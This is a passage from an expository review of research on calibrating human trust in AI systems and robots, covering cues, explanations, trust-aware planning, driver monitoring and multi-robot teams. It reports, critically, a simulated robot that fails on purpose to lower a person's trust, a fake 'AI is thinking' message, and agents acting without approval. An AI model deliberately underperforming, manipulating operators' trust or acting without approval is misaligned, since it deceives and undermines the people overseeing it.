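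Every group could see the drone's reliability on the indicator throughout, so the experiment shows that a cue can help when a constant display of reliability has failed. It does not show that the cue had to depend on the participant's behaviour, because no group saw the written warning at every storm checkpoint. A program that displayed the warning whenever thunder started might have worked as well, and it would need a weather report but no information about the operator.

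### Cues for under-trust as well

Okamura repeated the inspection task with 70 people and changed the weather twice, after the eighth and sixteenth checkpoints. In fine weather, the drone was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for people inspecting by hand in a separate test. In the storm, the drone was right 50 percent of the time and people 79 percent. Choosing Manual too often in fine weather therefore counted as under-trust, and the same written warning appeared after the participant pressed Manual. The table shows how often each group chose Manual in each period.

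| Weather and cue | People | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, storm, fine; no cue | 17 | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Fine, storm, fine; cue | 18 | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, fine, storm; no cue | 21 | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, fine, storm; cue | 14 | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The cue again had a clear effect on over-trust when a storm followed fine weather, but the evidence for an effect on under-trust is weaker. When the first storm cleared, manual choices fell by 23 percentage points with the cue and 14 without it. Only the fall with the cue was statistically significant, but Okamura tested each group separately, so this does not show that the cue caused a larger fall. Reducing under-trust could also improve accuracy only slightly, because the drone was just five points more accurate than a person in fine weather. Ten fewer manual choices in every hundred would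 raise accuracy by half a point.

In the second-to-last row, people without a cue doubled their manual choices when the second storm came. They had seen both kinds of weather by then, and Okamura thinks they had learned how the drone behaved. If so, the cue mainly helped people make sooner an adjustment they would have learned to make anyway. That is still valuable if early mistakes are serious.

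In a third study, 32 people guided a drone along a 10 km course. They could take over from the autopilot at any moment, and a written cue appeared when they had recently been steering too much or too little for the weather. In fine weather, they steered by hand 51 percent of the time with the cue and 67 percent without it. The figures were 74 and 69 percent in a storm, and 48 and 57 percent after the storm had passed.

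| Who flew the drone | Average distance from the centre of the course |
|---|---|
| Person and autopilot, no cue | 3.51 m |
| Person alone | 3.06 m |
| Autopilot alone | 2.72 m |
| Person and autopilot, with cue | 2.39 m |

Without the cue, people and the autopilot together did worse than either alone, probably because people took over at the wrong times. The difference between the groups with and without the cue was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Forty percent of participants said afterwards that they had taken over when the drone seemed about to leave the course, so they were evidently watching its movements more than its reliability indicator.

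Like the first experiment, both studies compared the indicator alone with the indicator plus a cue. Neither included a group that received the cue constantly.

### Leaving out the messages that would not help

A constant message might work just as well as a selective one and still be a nuisance, especially if a robot speaks it aloud. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, tried to find out which messages a system could leave out without harm. Their program, Pred-RC, does the following before each task:

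1. It estimates the probability that the AI will succeed.
2. It predicts how likely the person is to hand the task to the AI if she sees the AI's confidence, and how likely if she does not.
3. It displays the confidence only if doing so would bring the person's likelihood of relying on the AI closer to the AI's likelihood of success by more than a set amount.

Suppose the AI has a 90 percent chance of success. If the message would raise the person's chance of handing over the task from 85 to 88 percent, it brings that chance only 3 percentage points closer to the AI's chance of success, and the program can omit it. If the message would raise it from 50 to 85 percent, the improvement is 35 points and the message is worth displaying. A neural network predicts the person's choice using the tasks she has seen the AI attempt and the messages she has already received. It correctly predicted about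 82 percent of people's choices.

Fukuchi and Yamada had people type the characters in 60 distorted images or let an AI do it. They first randomly varied how often 151 people saw the AI's confidence, from never to always. The less often these people saw it, the worse they were at choosing which images to leave to the AI. Among another 52 people, for whom Pred-RC chose when to show the confidence, showing it less often made little difference to how well they chose, within the range tested.

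This design does include constant display, as one extreme of the random group. Selecting which messages to show let people do about as well with fewer of them, but their decisions were no better than when they saw the confidence every time. The two groups also joined the experiment separately, and around 40 percent of each had already dropped out because they failed questions about the instructions. Differences between the remaining people could explain part of the result.

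### Explanations for and against the AI's advice

The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* tested whether a message can work better when people see it less often. Participants solved 30 problems with an AI's help. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer, and then learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

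Groups of 30 graduates answered science questions with two options, and groups of 20 doctors diagnosed invented patients from lists of symptoms. The AI was simulated so the researchers could fix how often it was right. In the main version, it was right on 71 percent of problems. In a second version of the science task, it was right on 64 percent and was overconfident.

The ratings predicted what doctors would do next. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. These figures cover only cases in which the doctor had first chosen a different diagnosis.

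The researchers then changed the message according to the latest rating. If the rating was below 5, the participant saw a few sentences supporting the AI's answer and had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. If it was above 8, she saw one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong.

When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13 to 31 percent, depending on the task, and raised final accuracy by 10 to 19 percent. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23 percent and raised accuracy by 8 to 20 percent. Most of the improvements at low trust and all of those at high trust were significant compared with a group that saw no explanations.

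Explanations helped less in other groups, which saw one with every problem. Always showing doctors supporting explanations made their final decisions less accurate than showing none. On the science questions with the better AI, constant supporting explanations made people with low trust reject correct advice more often. The researchers suspect that people who read an explanation every time see many persuasive arguments for wrong answers and stop believing any of them. Constant counter-explanations also had weaker effects, and with the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with them than with no explanations.

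This is the best evidence that the timing of a message matters as well as its content, but the significance tests compared the adaptive groups only with people who saw no explanation. The explanations themselves also affected trust, so the groups that always saw one could differ in who had low trust and when.

Another experiment replaced the simulated AI with a language model, LLaMA-3.1. It compared adaptive explanations with no explanations, but did not test constant ones.

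| When people first disagreed with the AI | No explanations | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice, trust below 5 | 65% | 44% |
| Accepted wrong advice, trust above 8 | 56% | 42% |
| Final answer correct, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58% | 68% |

All of these results depend on people reporting their trust after each problem. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from the record of the work, using rules such as the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. The estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at 0.51 for the best method. No method scored above 0.5 on F1, which penalizes both missed moments of high or low trust and false alarms. A score of 0.5 could mean that the system misses half the moments when it should act and is wrong half the times it acts. A working system using these estimates would often show a counter-explanation to someone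 who already doubted the AI.

The trigger also used the level of trust, H, rather than the gap between H and M. If an AI is right 95 percent of the time, a trust rating of 9 may be fully deserved, and a counter-explanation might lead the operator to reject good advice. *Adjust for Trust* itself suggests that future work take account of how much trust the AI deserves.

### Varying how much the interface reveals

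Besides adding or omitting one message, a system can vary how much detail it gives. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, define transparency as the amount and usefulness of the information an automated aid provides. They used people's behaviour in experiments to build a probabilistic model of how trust and workload change as people work with a decision aid. A controller then estimated trust and workload and chose the level of transparency accordingly.

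Workload matters because operators need time to read detailed explanations. Suppose two operators under-trust a search robot by the same amount. One is waiting for its next report and has time to study the sensor readings behind its last decision. The other is talking to an injured person, and the readings would only distract her. A controller that estimated only trust would show both operators the same information.

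Akash and colleagues compared three such control policies with an aid that did not adapt, in tests with people, and concluded that changing transparency in this way can optimise a team's performance. A fixed aid is a better comparison than no information, but it shows the value of monitoring only if it uses the best single level of detail. Suppose teams score 70 with little detail, 80 with a moderate amount and 75 with a lot. Teams that score 78 with an adaptive aid would do better than those with two of the three fixed settings, but worse than those that always get a moderate amount of detail.

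More detail may also change behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. In the 2026 experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from a language model, half of them wrong. A control group saw only the answers. The other three groups also saw how uncertain the model was, in one of three forms:

| Form | What people saw | Effect compared with no uncertainty information |
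|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | A bar showing one percentage | Less confidence in their own answers |
| Reasoning steps | A diagram of claims for and against the answer, each with a percentage | Less confidence in their own answers, and fewer checks of outside sources |
| Single words | Red shading, darker where the model was less sure of a word | More agreement with the model |

None of the three forms reliably improved accuracy. The most detailed one made people agree with the AI more, although half of the AI's answers were wrong. The diagram of reasoning steps led people to search the web less and follow fewer of the links provided, perhaps because reading the diagram felt like checking the answer.

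The lack of improvement may be because the questions were too hard for people without medical training, as Villavicencio and colleagues suggest. The uncertainty figures may be another reason. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good figures, because they wanted the display to be as overconfident as real language models often are. Showing low uncertainty for a wrong answer encourages people to trust it, which is the mistake the display should prevent. The model's uncertainty about a word also differs from the chance that the sentence is false.

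Each form also used its own calculation method and type of picture, so the amount of detail was not the only difference between the groups. All the groups with uncertainty information saw it constantly, so the experiment cannot show whether selective display would have worked better. More detail did not steadily make people more careful here, which is a problem for any controller that treats transparency only as a matter of showing more or less. The controller would have to learn the effect of each form separately.

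Explaining how the AI reached its answer has had similar results. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people could see each step of a language model's decision process. Seeing the steps made people more critical but also overloaded them, and the team's performance did not improve.

Although the drone's constant indicator failed, constant displays can work in other settings. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, people who saw a system's confidence update as they worked had better calibrated trust than people who knew only its overall reliability (cited in Okamura and Yamada; Fukuchi and Yamada).

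### Asking for help

An AI can also tell the operator when it needs help. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) built an image classifier that displayed "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance" before the person decided whether to label a picture herself. They ran two rounds of the experiment with eight people in each. Everyone worked with two classifiers, both right 80 percent of the time. One based its requests on the probability it gave to its chosen label, which is often a poor guide to whether the label is right. The other used a second network trained to recognise the classifier's mistakes.

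In the first round, people reported about 34 percent more trust in the classifier that was better at self-assessment. Warmsley and colleagues report about 40 percent more trust and a 5 percent improvement in team performance across the whole study. The extra trust could well be deserved, because a classifier that is wrong one time in five but flags most of its mistakes is more useful than one that is equally accurate but flags few.

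Both classifiers adapted their requests for help to the person, and no version asked at a fixed level of confidence. The comparison therefore shows the value of good self-assessment but not the value of adapting.

The first round's adaptation rule could also have made over-trust worse. The classifier began by requesting help whenever its confidence was below 50 percent. This limit fell by five points each time the person ignored a request and rose by five each time she stepped in without being asked. An operator who over-trusts the classifier and ignores four requests would lower the limit to 30 percent. The classifier would then not request help with a label in which it had 40 percent confidence, although this operator most needs the request. The trained model that replaced the rule in the second round also took account of whether the person was likely to help, so it might have the same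 fault.

The system in the second round estimated trust without asking for it, with a typical error under 2 points on a scale of 100. This looks far better than the estimates in *Adjust for Trust*, but Warmsley and colleagues asked people to rate their trust over the whole session so far, while showing them their previous rating and their average. This encourages ratings that change little, which are easy to predict.

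### Repair and dampening

Messages that raise trust and messages that lower it need separate tests, because success with one kind is weak evidence of success with the other. The table gives invented examples for the pothole drone and shows what an operator could later check.

| Purpose | Message | Example | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Apology | "Sorry for missing that pothole." | Very little |
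| Repair | Explanation | "Rain blurred the image." | Whether mistakes happen mainly in rain |
| Repair | Promise | "You will get an alert when an image is blurred." | Whether the alerts come |
| Dampening | Warning | "This choice might not be a good idea." | Whether the other choice works better |
| Dampening | Stated limit | "Half of all storm inspections are wrong." | The record in storms |

According to *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, people are unlikely to cooperate unless the expected benefit outweighs the added risk. On this view, if a drone misses a pothole, an apology alone does little to repair trust, since the drone is just as likely to miss the next one. An explanation can show the operator when the risk is lower, and a promise can reduce the risk if the drone keeps it.

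The supporting explanations in *Adjust for Trust* gave people something to assess, and they worked when trust was low. The same researchers also tried to repair trust without giving people any new information. When a participant's trust was low, the screen displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice appeared, although the AI was doing no extra work. This did not reduce under-reliance or improve decisions. The message was also untrue, so a system that relied on it could be accused of manipulation even if it worked.

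Dampening reduced over-reliance without giving participants any new information. When trust was high, the researchers made participants wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could give a final answer. No group had to wait every time, so a pause built into every decision might work as well, though it would slow down people whose trust was already right.

The wording of a warning can affect how well it works. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while the more impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. They also cite evidence that plainly stating a language model's limitations can reduce over-trust. In CRiDiT, by contrast, fixed prompts to verify the chatbot's output usually did not change the trust estimate. Okamura's written cue may have worked better because it appeared straight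 after a particular choice and the participant had an obvious alternative, whereas checking a chatbot's legal answer takes effort and skill.

Repeated failures lower the level of trust that repair should restore. Explaining the robot's late arrival was justified because the operator's trust was 0.40 and the robot still deserved 0.60. If the robot then loses its signal several more times and deserves only 0.45, her trust of 0.40 is nearly right, and a message that raised it to 0.60 would create over-trust. A system that apologises after every failure without re-estimating M would cause this over-trust for as long as the operator kept accepting its apologies.

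She may also stop accepting them. The results for constant explanations in *Adjust for Trust* suggest that a message that works when it is rare can lose its effect when the AI is often wrong and keeps repeating it. A broken promise may do more damage than the original failure, because it gives her a reason to doubt the robot's messages as well as its navigation. The drone can safely promise alerts about blurred images only if it can detect the blur, and keeping that promise requires a change in what the drone does.

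## Changing what the AI does

An AI can also respond to a trust gap by changing how it works, such as by reordering its tasks, moving more slowly or handing decisions to the operator. These changes directly affect the result of the work, so a mistaken one can do more harm than an unnecessary warning on a screen.

### A robot that clears a table

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues had people work with a robot arm that cleared three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object. The score table lists the points for each outcome. Its last column, calculated from these points, shows how often the arm must succeed to earn as many points on average as leaving the object to the person.

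| Object | Robot moves it | Robot drops it | Person moves it | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

The robot could handle every object, but inexperienced participants feared for the glass and stopped the arm from moving it.

To get round this, the robot planned its moves using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process describes a task mathematically by listing the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, and the probability and reward of every result. A planner can then calculate which actions will earn the most reward over the whole task. "Partially observable" means that part of the situation is hidden from the planner. Here the robot could see which objects were left but not how much the person trusted it, so it kept a probability for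 each level of trust from 1 to 7.

The planner also needs to know how people behave. Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot reaching for objects, decided each time whether to step in, and rated their trust after seeing the result. From this they built two models:

- *How results change trust.* A success raised trust and a failure lowered it, with the largest falls among people whose trust had been high. When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly.
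- *How trust changes decisions.* The more a person trusts the robot, the more likely she thinks it is to succeed. She weighs that chance against the points at stake. Trust therefore matters most for the glass and hardly at all for a bottle, which costs nothing to drop.

The evidence for the second model is modest. It fitted people's decisions only slightly better than a model that ignored trust (log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4), even though it had more adjustable parameters.

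### When building trust helps and when it does harm

A small invented version of the task shows how the planner reasons. There is one bottle and one glass. The person always lets the robot move the bottle, which it never drops. She lets it move the glass with probability 0.5 at the start, or 0.8 once she has seen it move the bottle. If the robot never drops the glass either, the two possible orders are worth:

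Bottle first: 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4

Glass first: 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5

A robot that always goes for the largest immediate reward would start with the glass and lose 0.9 points on average. Moving the bottle first is better because it earns a point and makes the person more willing to leave the glass to the robot.

Now suppose the robot succeeds with the glass only 60 percent of the time. Each attempt is then worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8 points, and the order of the two values reverses:

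Bottle first: 1 + 0.8 × (−1.8) = −0.44

Glass first: 0.5 × (−1.8) + 1 = 0.10

Building trust does harm here because it leads the person to allow an attempt she should stop. This reverses at the break-even rate of 75 percent. Below that rate, the robot does best to leave the glass to her, which earns 1 point.

The calculation works only if the robot's estimate of its own success rate is accurate. A robot that succeeds 60 percent of the time but estimates its rate at 90 percent would calculate that moving the bottle first is better, and would then break more glasses. The result also depends on the penalty for a broken glass, which Chen and colleagues set by hand. If the penalty were less than 4.5 points, building trust would be the better choice even at a 60 percent success rate.

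### What happened with people

Chen and colleagues tested the planner on 201 people who watched videos online and 20 people who worked with a real robot arm in a laboratory. About half of each group worked with the planner. The others worked with a robot that ignored trust and took the objects in order of reward, starting with the glass. Neither robot dropped anything.

The planner started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Online, people working with the planner stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass than people whose robot ignored trust. In the laboratory, nobody working with the planner stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71 percent less often for the glass. Teams with the planner scored significantly more points in both experiments.

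These results show that the order of the work matters, but not that the robot had to estimate trust. No group worked with a robot that followed the simple rule of always moving the bottles first, whatever the person did.

Average trust also did not differ significantly between the groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones. If so, the other robot would have gained a lot of trust whenever someone let it move the glass at the start, which could have made up for the times people stopped it. The planner may then have helped because people trusted its robot enough when it reached for the glass, even though the planner did not raise average trust.

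Chen and colleagues tested over-trust only in simulation. When they gave the robot a 90 percent chance of breaking the glass, it reached for the glass first, when the person was most likely to stop it. They then allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the value of a bottle to 0.3 points. Under the new plan, the robot reached for the can first to see how the person reacted. If she did nothing, the robot took this as a sign of high trust and deliberately failed with the bottles to lower her trust, so that she would stop it when it reached for the glass. If she stepped in, it had no need to lower her trust and did not fail on purpose.

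Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. This supports the case against maximising trust, but failing on purpose is a poor way to lower it. If the robot had left the glass to the person and moved everything else successfully, the team would have earned 2.9 points. The simulated robot did not have that option, and the real arm could not speak. A robot that can display "Please move the glass yourself" does not need to drop bottles. A planner that can stage failures might also learn to exploit the person's reactions in other ways.

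The model treats the robot's abilities as fixed. This is a serious limitation for a trust management system, because changes in ability are one of the main reasons to use such a system. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies a similar planner to a robot that moves through a shared workspace. The planner estimates trust from which incident the robot meets, how well the robot handles it and whether the person takes over.

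### Learning from interruptions

Chen's planner needed data from more than 200 people before it could start. In *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha describe a method that needs no such data. The robot estimates trust by noting when its operator interrupts it. They call the estimate "inverse" because earlier research on trust in computing mostly measured how far a machine should trust others, whereas their robot estimates how far its operator trusts it.

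The robot keeps a score for its current behaviour:

score = sum of (weight × result)

The result is +1 if the robot completes a command and −1 if the operator interrupts it. The weight is between 0 and 1, so an interruption can count for more if the robot injured someone than if it moved too slowly. If the score reaches +5, the robot decides that its behaviour is trustworthy and keeps it. If the score reaches −5, the robot switches to another behaviour and starts a new score. Between those limits, it continues the same behaviour and keeps updating the score.

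To choose its next behaviour, the robot finds the rejected one that took longest to reach −5. It then makes the smallest change to that behaviour that it has not already tried.

Floyd and colleagues tested this on a simulated robotic vehicle driving between two points in a town. The robot could vary its speed and its distance from obstacles, with 20 possible values for each. Three simulated operators had different reasons for interrupting it. In a second paper, *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014) gave the robot a memory of earlier searches and their results. They also counted failed tasks against the score.

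| Simulated operator | Usually interrupts if | Settings the robot kept | Behaviours tried, no memory | Behaviours tried, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | The trip takes over 15 seconds | At least 3.5 metres per second | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| Safety-focused | The robot hits something | At least 0.4 metres from obstacles | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Balanced | Either happens | Both of the above | 27.0 | 1.8 |

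The search found a problem that a designer could easily miss. A distance of 0.9 metres never satisfied the two operators who cared about time, because it sent the vehicle through a narrow gap where it had to slow down.

The memory matters because searching for an acceptable behaviour is hard on the operator. The robot rejects a behaviour only after at least five interruptions or failures, so trying 20 behaviours means nearly a hundred interruptions or failures, which few real operators would put up with. The robot's memory held cases from the same three kinds of operator it later worked with, so the improvement might be smaller with other kinds.

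The upper threshold is also easy to reach. If every command has a weight of 1 and the operator interrupts 30 percent of them, independently of one another, the score will reach +5 before −5 about 99 percent of the time, and the robot will settle on the behaviour despite her frequent interruptions.

Some evidence suggests that interruptions reflect trust. Floyd and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar measure, based on warnings and takeovers, closely matched operators' answers to trust surveys. They assume that operators rarely interrupt for other reasons, such as a change of plan, and their simulated operators never interrupted for such reasons.

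A more basic problem is that the method estimates how much the operator trusts the robot, but not how trustworthy the robot is. The speed-focused operator seldom interrupted after a collision, so the robot learned what she would tolerate rather than how to drive safely, and sometimes settled on a distance of only 0.1 metres from obstacles. Similarly, an operator who has stopped watching never interrupts, and the robot will treat the lack of interruptions as approval. The method can therefore help fit a robot to an operator's preferences or detect that she is losing trust in it, but it cannot detect over-trust.

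### Variable autonomy

When the robot in the small example succeeded with the glass only 60 percent of the time, the best plan was to let the person move it. Variable autonomy makes such handovers a normal part of the team's work by shifting decisions between the human and the AI during a task. There are several levels between full human control and full AI control. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025) describes a scale on which an agent at level 5 suggests an action and waits for approval, while an agent at level 7 or above acts and only informs the person.

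Webb and Hunt would let the operator, the robot or a remote command centre start a handover. Each may have information the others lack. The operator may see that a building is about to collapse, the robot's software may detect a failing sensor, and the command centre may learn that the mission has changed. A sensible rule would let any of them reduce the robot's autonomy but require a human decision to increase it, because an unnecessary reduction usually only wastes time. But a reduction can be dangerous if the robot hands control to an operator who is busy with a casualty.

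Webb and Hunt want the team's plan to specify precisely when a handover happens, especially if the system itself changes the level of autonomy when some quantity passes a threshold. They suggest considering both trust in the robot and the moral stakes, but they give no figures.

The break-even rates for the table-clearing task suggest a way to set a threshold. If a success gains G points and a failure loses L, compared with letting the person do the job, then:

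required trust = L / (L + G)

For the glass this is 9 / (9 + 3), or 0.75, and for the can it is 0.67. A robot that deserves trust of 0.70 could therefore move the can alone but should leave the glass.

The system should compare this requirement with M, not H. If it used H, an operator's over-trust would let the same robot take the glass. H is still useful for predicting whether the operator will accept the arrangement or step in anyway.

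If M hovers around 0.75, control of the glass could switch back and forth repeatedly. Two thresholds would prevent this. For example, the robot could give up control when M falls below 0.75 and get it back only when M rises above 0.85.

The formula cannot be used when nobody can quantify the loss. In such cases, like Webb and Hunt's example of the civilian, the robot should recognise the type of situation and pass the decision to a person, however well it has performed.

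### Lowering the trust a task requires

If the robot succeeds with the glass 60 percent of the time and the task requires 75 percent, changing how the team does the job can make the attempt worthwhile, but an apology or a run of successfully moved bottles cannot.

Suppose the person holds a hand under the glass while the robot moves it, and catches two of every three glasses the robot drops. The average loss per drop is then 3 points instead of 9. The trust required is now 3 / (3 + 3), or 0.50, which is less than the robot warrants.

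| Response | Average points for the glass |
|---|---|
| Build trust until the person allows every attempt | −1.8 |
| Person moves the glass | 0 |
| Robot moves it while the person is ready to catch it | 0.6 |

The robot is no better than before, and the person doesn't need to trust it any more. But she can't do anything else while she holds her hand out. If the team loses more than 0.6 points because of that, she should move the glass herself.

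Giving up control might also repair trust, because it shows that the AI is acting on its apology. Kroon tested this with 30 people, who each led a team with two AI agents on a simulated search-and-rescue mission. About a third of the way through, the agents began to act without approval. The agent responsible then promised to do better. For one of the two groups, it also lowered its own level of automation and gave the person the option of restricting its cooperation with the other agent.

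Trust, measured at three points, did not differ significantly between the groups, but with so few participants the study could have detected only a large difference. Participants also said the agents' communication was not what they had expected, which may have mattered more to them than a change in authority. The lower level of automation could still have been useful even if it had no effect on trust, because an agent that has to ask before acting has fewer chances to do something the operator does not want.

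### Driver monitoring in cars

The closest thing to a trust management system in wide use is the software that checks whether drivers are paying attention. Many new cars have partial automation, which keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly insistent alerts and may eventually turn the automation off.

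Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied this in Tesla's Autopilot. The research came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The cars were 2020 models that used a sensor in the steering wheel to infer whether the driver was holding it. If the sensor detected no steering force for a while, the following could happen:

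1. A blue light flashed on the screen, with an instruction to turn the wheel slightly.
2. The light flashed faster and a tone sounded.
3. Two tones sounded.
4. A continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip. This is a lockout.

Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove the cars for a month. The table shows the weekly results, with estimated rates per 1,000 miles on Autopilot in the first two columns.

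| Week | Alerts that ended at stage 1 | Alerts that went further | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The alerts changed what drivers did. By the fourth week, drivers were letting far fewer alerts escalate, but they were also triggering more of them. The share of time they had both hands off the wheel in the seconds around a stage 1 alert had risen by 33 percentage points. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did anything unpleasant. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, argues that if drivers are trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel, that is what they will do.

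It is unclear whether this made driving more dangerous. IIHS points out that longer lapses of attention increase the risk of a crash, so several short ones may be better than one long one. But if lapses become frequent enough, the attention between them is of little use. The study was also small, and it had no group without alerts, so some of the change may have come from drivers getting used to the car. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so it is hard to tell whether lockouts discouraged people in general.

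The sensor was a poor guide to attention. Where the video was clear enough to tell, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel in 52 percent of the cases that ended at stage 1 and in eight of the nine that ended in a lockout. Drivers also silenced 126 alerts by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, by Ian Reagan and colleagues, found a similar pattern in 29 people who each drove a Volvo for four weeks. All three groups were distracted more often when using Volvo's Pilot Assist than when driving without automation. In two groups, the distraction increased in the second half of the month. The third group drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders, but was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout. This doesn't prove that the update failed, because the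 researchers had recruited only frequent highway drivers for that group.

Better sensors would make it harder for drivers to silence the alerts by just nudging the steering wheel. To earn a good rating in IIHS's *partial automation safeguards*, a system must, among other things, monitor both the driver's eyes and hands. Of the 14 systems rated under the 2024 test protocol, IIHS judged one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

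Carmakers can also change how the automation behaves. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that the Ford and Nissan systems in the study stayed on when the driver adjusted the steering within the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stopped keeping the car centred. A system that stops helping whenever the driver steers gives the driver a reason not to steer.

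The overall benefit of partial automation is still disputed. IIHS says in its ratings that there is no evidence that it makes driving safer. Harkey was more positive in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), saying that these systems can improve safety but might also enable more distraction.

### Attention is not trust

Mueller and colleagues note that no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. A monitor can only infer attention from behaviour, such as where the driver looks and whether she holds the wheel. Trust is even harder to infer. A driver who distrusts the automation may still look down at an urgent message, and one who trusts it completely may keep a hand on the wheel to avoid the alerts. The monitor would warn only the first driver, although the second driver's complete trust is more dangerous.

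Driver monitoring also does not compare trust with trustworthiness. It requires the driver to stay attentive however well or badly the automation is handling the road. Autopilot's alerts vary in timing with the road and the driver's behaviour, but they are always meant to regain her attention, not to improve her understanding of what the car can do. This makes the system simpler and in some ways safer than a trust comparator, because an overestimate of the car's ability cannot cause it to allow inattention.

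Operators may adapt to a system that estimates trust from behaviour, as the drivers did. If a system warns an operator whenever she accepts ten road images in a row without opening one, she may learn to open every ninth image and close it at once. The system would record more checking and lower its estimate of her trust, although her trust had not changed and she was still not looking for damage. An occasional image with a known defect would be a better test, because she could pass it only by looking.

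## Trust in teams of several people and machines

The loop described so far has one operator, one AI and one trust gap. A team of two people and four drones has eight gaps, one for each pairing of a person with a drone. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) notes that there is very little research on trust in such teams. Running a separate copy of the loop for each pair could miss changes in trust, because a message about one drone can change how people see the others, and people tell each other what they think of the drones.

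### One faulty drone among four

People sometimes apply one level of trust to a whole system instead of judging each part separately. Researchers call this system-wide trust. According to *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), earlier studies had found it in simple tasks such as judging gauges, but not in realistic work with several autonomous machines.

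In a 2023 experiment by the same three researchers, one drone that was right 70 percent of the time lowered people's trust in three that were always right. The researchers also tested ways to reduce this effect. The published statistics, which de Visser and colleagues reproduce, imply that the experiment had 161 participants.

The spill-over was significant only among people who received information about each drone's performance. When all four drones were perfect, this information greatly raised trust and reduced checking. A single faulty drone undid part of this benefit. Informed people with a faulty drone also spent longer looking at the perfect drones' images than informed people whose drones all worked.

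Among people with a faulty drone, those who received the information still made more accurate decisions than those who did not. The spill-over wasted time, because checking a perfect drone cannot improve the result. Combining the information with scenario-based training produced the best checking rates and response times.

PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, and concludes that the spread of distrust from unreliable drones to reliable ones can be reduced. But the informed participants in the 2023 experiment could also tell which drone was faulty, and their distrust still spread to the others.

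Spill-over can be reasonable. If four drones run the same software, a fault in one is evidence about the others. Spill-over was a mistake in this experiment because people had information showing that the other three drones worked perfectly.

Because of spill-over, correcting an operator's trust in one machine can make her trust in others less accurate. Suppose her trust in each of four drones is 0.90, but one is faulty and deserves 0.70, while the others deserve 1.00. A warning correctly lowers her trust in the faulty drone to 0.70, but also lowers her trust in each of the others to 0.80. The total gap between her trust and the trust the drones deserve, ignoring signs, rises from 0.50 to 0.60. A better warning would name the faulty drone and state that the other three are still working normally. The system should then estimate her trust in all four again.

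### A machine's trust in a person

In a team, a machine may also have to judge whether it can rely on a person. Tielman and colleagues call this artificial trust. It could be a number in the machine's software that represents how likely a teammate is to do a task successfully and affects what the machine does next. In their example, an agent needs help and can ask either a person who is busy and far away or one who is idle and close by. The agent should have low artificial trust in the busy person for this task, even though she has done nothing wrong.

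Some researchers object to saying that a machine trusts people, because they believe only humans can trust. They prefer the term "expected reliability". People also worry that a machine will classify them as untrustworthy or wrongly overrule them. Tielman and colleagues keep the word "trust" but suggest that a machine should err towards trusting people too much, especially in morally sensitive situations.

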